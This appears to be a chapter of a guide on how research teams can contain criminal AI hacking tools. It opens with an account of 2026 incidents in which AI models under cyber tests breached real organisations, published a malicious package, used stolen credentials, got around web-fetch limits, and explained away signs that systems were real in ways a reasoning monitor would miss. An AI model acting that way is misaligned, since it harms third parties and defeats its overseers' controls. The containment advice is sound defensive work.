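Most of the AI incidents of 2026 began with an ordinary kind of test, in which the tester hides secret text on a computer in a simulated network and the model has to break in and find it. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models taking such tests had entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

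The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

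Several ordinary precautions were missing:

- Nobody had properly checked, before the tests began, that the internet was closed.
- The prompts did not state which systems the model could attack.
- One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.
- Nobody was watching the tests as they ran, although each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it normally puts around its models to measure what they could do. That is reasonable if the test is sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

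Detection was slow as well. Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a group of records that included the January incident. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

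In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident with the software package because the model repeatedly wrote that the environment was simulated. This is Anthropic's own account, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

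A correct configuration would not have prevented every incident that year. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the institute no longer allows such access as standard. OpenAI's models escaped a properly isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems.

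Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from tests and everyday work at the company. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified each agency. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case a model told a local police department that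 it might have information about a homicide.

A filter that looked only for attacks would have let the police tip through, since it was just a few sentences typed into a public form. GQ's rule of blocking everything nobody has specifically approved would have stopped it. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since moved toward that rule by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

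### What carries over to a criminal tool

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, the test environment has no internet access except a connection to the model, and the testers verify this before every evaluation. They also check that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another one. They tell the model what it may and may not touch, using an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment that could be false. An automatic monitor watches each run, ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope, and alerts a person.

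Nearly all of this would also make sense for a criminal tool, but Anthropic was testing its own models. It could read their reasoning, rerun them from any point and compare them with earlier versions, and the models had been through safety training. The buyer of a criminal agent may not know which model it uses, and the seller can replace that model or rewrite its instructions at any time. An instruction to stay within scope is much less reliable when the seller may have told the agent to ignore such requests. The network therefore has to enforce the limits, even if the prompt also states them.

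Anthropic recommends that testers first ask the model to look for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. If a criminal agent sends its work to the seller's server, this exercise would give the seller a list of the laboratory's weak points. A human tester or a model running locally should do the search instead.

The seller's motives also differ. Irregular made a mistake while trying to help, but a criminal seller may see the customer as another victim.

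### Containment for four forms of tool

How a team should contain a tool depends mostly on where the tool runs and whether it can act without being asked.

| Form of tool | Main danger | Main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | The seller sees every prompt | A separate computer and account; nothing confidential in the prompts | The seller keeps the prompts and answers |
| Downloaded program | It attacks or spies on its buyer | A spare computer behind a gateway that blocks everything at first | Unknown flaws in the isolation; delayed attacks |
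| Downloaded weights | Somebody copies or steals them | Few accounts with access; no outgoing connections | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Agent that acts by itself | It attacks a stranger | A closed network of invented targets, with live monitoring | The connection to its backend model |

#### A hosted chatbot

With a chatbot on the seller's website, the researcher's computer receives only text and perhaps a few files, so there is little for a gateway to block. But the seller receives the prompts, which may reveal who the researcher is, what the study is about and what the researcher already knows. The seller can also reuse a well-written request for malware or show it to other customers.

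The team should write its prompts in advance and have somebody check them for real names, addresses and company details. Invented targets need checking too, because a made-up name can belong to a real company. Internet standards reserve some domain names, such as example.com, and some ranges of IP addresses for use in examples, and these are safer than invented ones. The team should keep any file the chatbot supplies on an isolated machine.

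A laboratory cannot contain what happens on the seller's server. If the chatbot writes a dangerous program for the researcher, the seller may have a copy, and asking the seller to delete it would be pointless. Some chatbots can also search the web or run code, as Xanthorox's switch for internet access suggested. Unless the team can turn these features off and confirm that they are off, it should not send a prompt that the service could carry out against a real system.

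#### A downloaded program

GQ's method suits a downloaded program best. The researchers install it on a machine that holds nothing of value and divert all its traffic to a sink. They then open only the connection the program needs to produce answers, which may be to the seller's server or to an AI company. They wipe the machine after each test.

The machine name and user name should also be meaningless, because a seller who receives a university's name from the tool knows who the customer is. In tests by Rossow and colleagues, more than a third of the active malware families sent out details such as the laboratory's IP address, the Windows user name or the exact version of Windows.

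Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a virtual machine, so Kreibich and colleagues also used small physical computers, which their system could wipe and reinstall in about six minutes. A physical machine on its own network also gives an escaped program fewer systems to break into, though it costs more and takes longer to reset than a virtual one. Neither arrangement helps if the program waits a month before doing anything, or hides stolen data in the one connection researchers have to leave open.

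#### Downloaded weights

A model's weights, its trained parameters, do nothing by themselves. Theft matters when the team has a model that isn't public, such as one bought from a criminal or one the researchers have made more dangerous for their experiment. If the model is already on a public website, a thief gains nothing by stealing the laboratory's copy.

A model file needs the same controls as any other valuable file. As part of its own security work in 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A small laboratory can do both and encrypt the drive. It should also take care when opening the file, because some model formats can run hidden code when loaded. It can first use an isolated machine to convert the file to a safer format that holds only the weights.

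But many models fit on a portable drive, so one unhappy colleague can get around all these safeguards by stealing a copy, which will keep working indefinitely. The best protection is to create a model no more dangerous than the research question requires, and to delete it when the study ends.

#### An agent that acts by itself

An agent needs something to attack, so the team has to build a small closed network of its own computers. It can also supply local stand-ins for the outside services the agent will look for, such as a mail server and a software repository, as GQ did with its sinks. Without them, the agent may fail because of the isolation, and the test won't measure what the product can do.

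Before every run, somebody should test that the internet can't be reached from inside the network. The only way out should lead to the backend model, through an intermediary computer that holds the access key and records all traffic. A person should be able to stop the run at once, and it should stop automatically if nobody is there.

That one connection is still a weakness. If it leads to the seller, the seller can watch the test and perhaps direct the agent. A team that can identify the backend model and get its developer's permission could bypass the seller by connecting directly to the developer.

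Some agents run entirely on the seller's server, where researchers cannot limit what they do. A researcher who gives such an agent a target is trusting a criminal's software to attack nothing else. In 2026, some of the best-funded AI companies could not ensure that their own models would attack only the targets they were given. A team can examine the agent's advertising, its code if that has leaked, and its answers to harmless questions, but it should not let the agent attack anything.

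### Storing and deleting harmful output

Once a tool has written malware, the team has to keep it contained. The first safeguard is to request only as much as the study needs. If ten samples are enough to answer the question, the team has no reason to store a thousand. Nobody needs to run the code if reading it is enough.

The samples should go in an encrypted archive on a drive that no ordinary backup or cloud service copies, because a laptop may send every new file to a company's server within seconds. Two or three named people should have access, and a log should record who opened what. Realistic phishing messages need the same treatment, especially if they imitate a real bank. An illegal image is still illegal to have even when it is locked away, so a team that gets one unexpectedly should stop the test and call its lawyer.

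Deletion is harder to plan because it conflicts with record-keeping. Other researchers may want to check the results, and a prosecutor may want to know what the team did. A reasonable compromise is to delete the working code on a date set in advance and keep the log, a description of each sample, and its hash, which lets the team recognise an exact copy found elsewhere. Anyone who expects an investigation should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

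#### Shared scanning services

The quickest way for researchers to check whether antivirus programs would catch the malware is to upload it to VirusTotal, as the Indiana team did. But VirusTotal shares uploaded files with antivirus companies and lets some paying customers download them, so a large group of people the team hasn't chosen can get the sample.

There is still a good argument for sharing the sample with antivirus companies, because they can learn to recognise it, which helps if the same tool has written something similar for a criminal. But a company may not handle the file safely. In Anthropic's test, one of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

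Uploads also make the evidence less reliable. Rossow and colleagues estimated that between 3% and 33% of the files submitted to a public malware-analysis service in one month were legitimate software, which other researchers might take for malware. Samples from a laboratory can make it look as if criminals are using a tool's output. If many laboratories upload such samples, searching VirusTotal for signs of real criminal use, as the Indiana team did, will stop working.

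Searching for a file's hash reveals much less, because the service never receives the file, but it rarely helps with newly written malware, which nobody has seen before. It is better to run several antivirus programs on an isolated machine with automatic sample-sharing switched off. This misses some detections, because many products rely partly on their makers' servers. If the team decides antivirus companies should have the samples, it can send them directly to a few and explain where the samples came from.

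### When something gets out

Even careful research can infect outsiders' computers, as the Menlo group accepted, so a team needs a plan for this before the first test. The plan should name a person who has permission to cut the connection without asking anyone, and the people who take over at night and on holidays.

Researchers have to stop a suspicious test before they investigate it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. That may suit a company running thousands of tests, but half an hour is a long time for a tool built to attack people. The malicious package in Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems in about an hour. Anthropic's newer monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens and then ends the task. This approach suits a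 small laboratory better, because after a false alarm the team only has to repeat a test.

After cutting the connection, the team should keep the machine and its logs as they are and work out what left the laboratory. The logs should be on another computer, where the tool couldn't have changed them. Searching all of them is better than searching only the ones that seem relevant, given how Anthropic missed its January incident. Outside evidence can also reveal a failure that the team's own system missed. Kreibich and colleagues, for example, regularly checked whether their addresses had appeared on public blocklists.

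The team should tell the people affected quickly, even if it doesn't yet understand everything that happened. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and contacted the three organisations four days later. A university that has infected a stranger's computer should try to be faster, since the owner may be able to limit the damage by changing a password. The team should explain what happened, what to look for and whom to call. Its contact list should include its internet provider, its lawyer, the police and any backend developer it has identified. If the tool has copied somebody's data, the team can store the data unread, following the Justice Department's advice on stolen files.

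The team can rehearse all this with a harmless program that tries to contact an outside server the team owns. If the connection succeeds, or if it fails and no alarm goes off, the laboratory isn't ready for the real tool.
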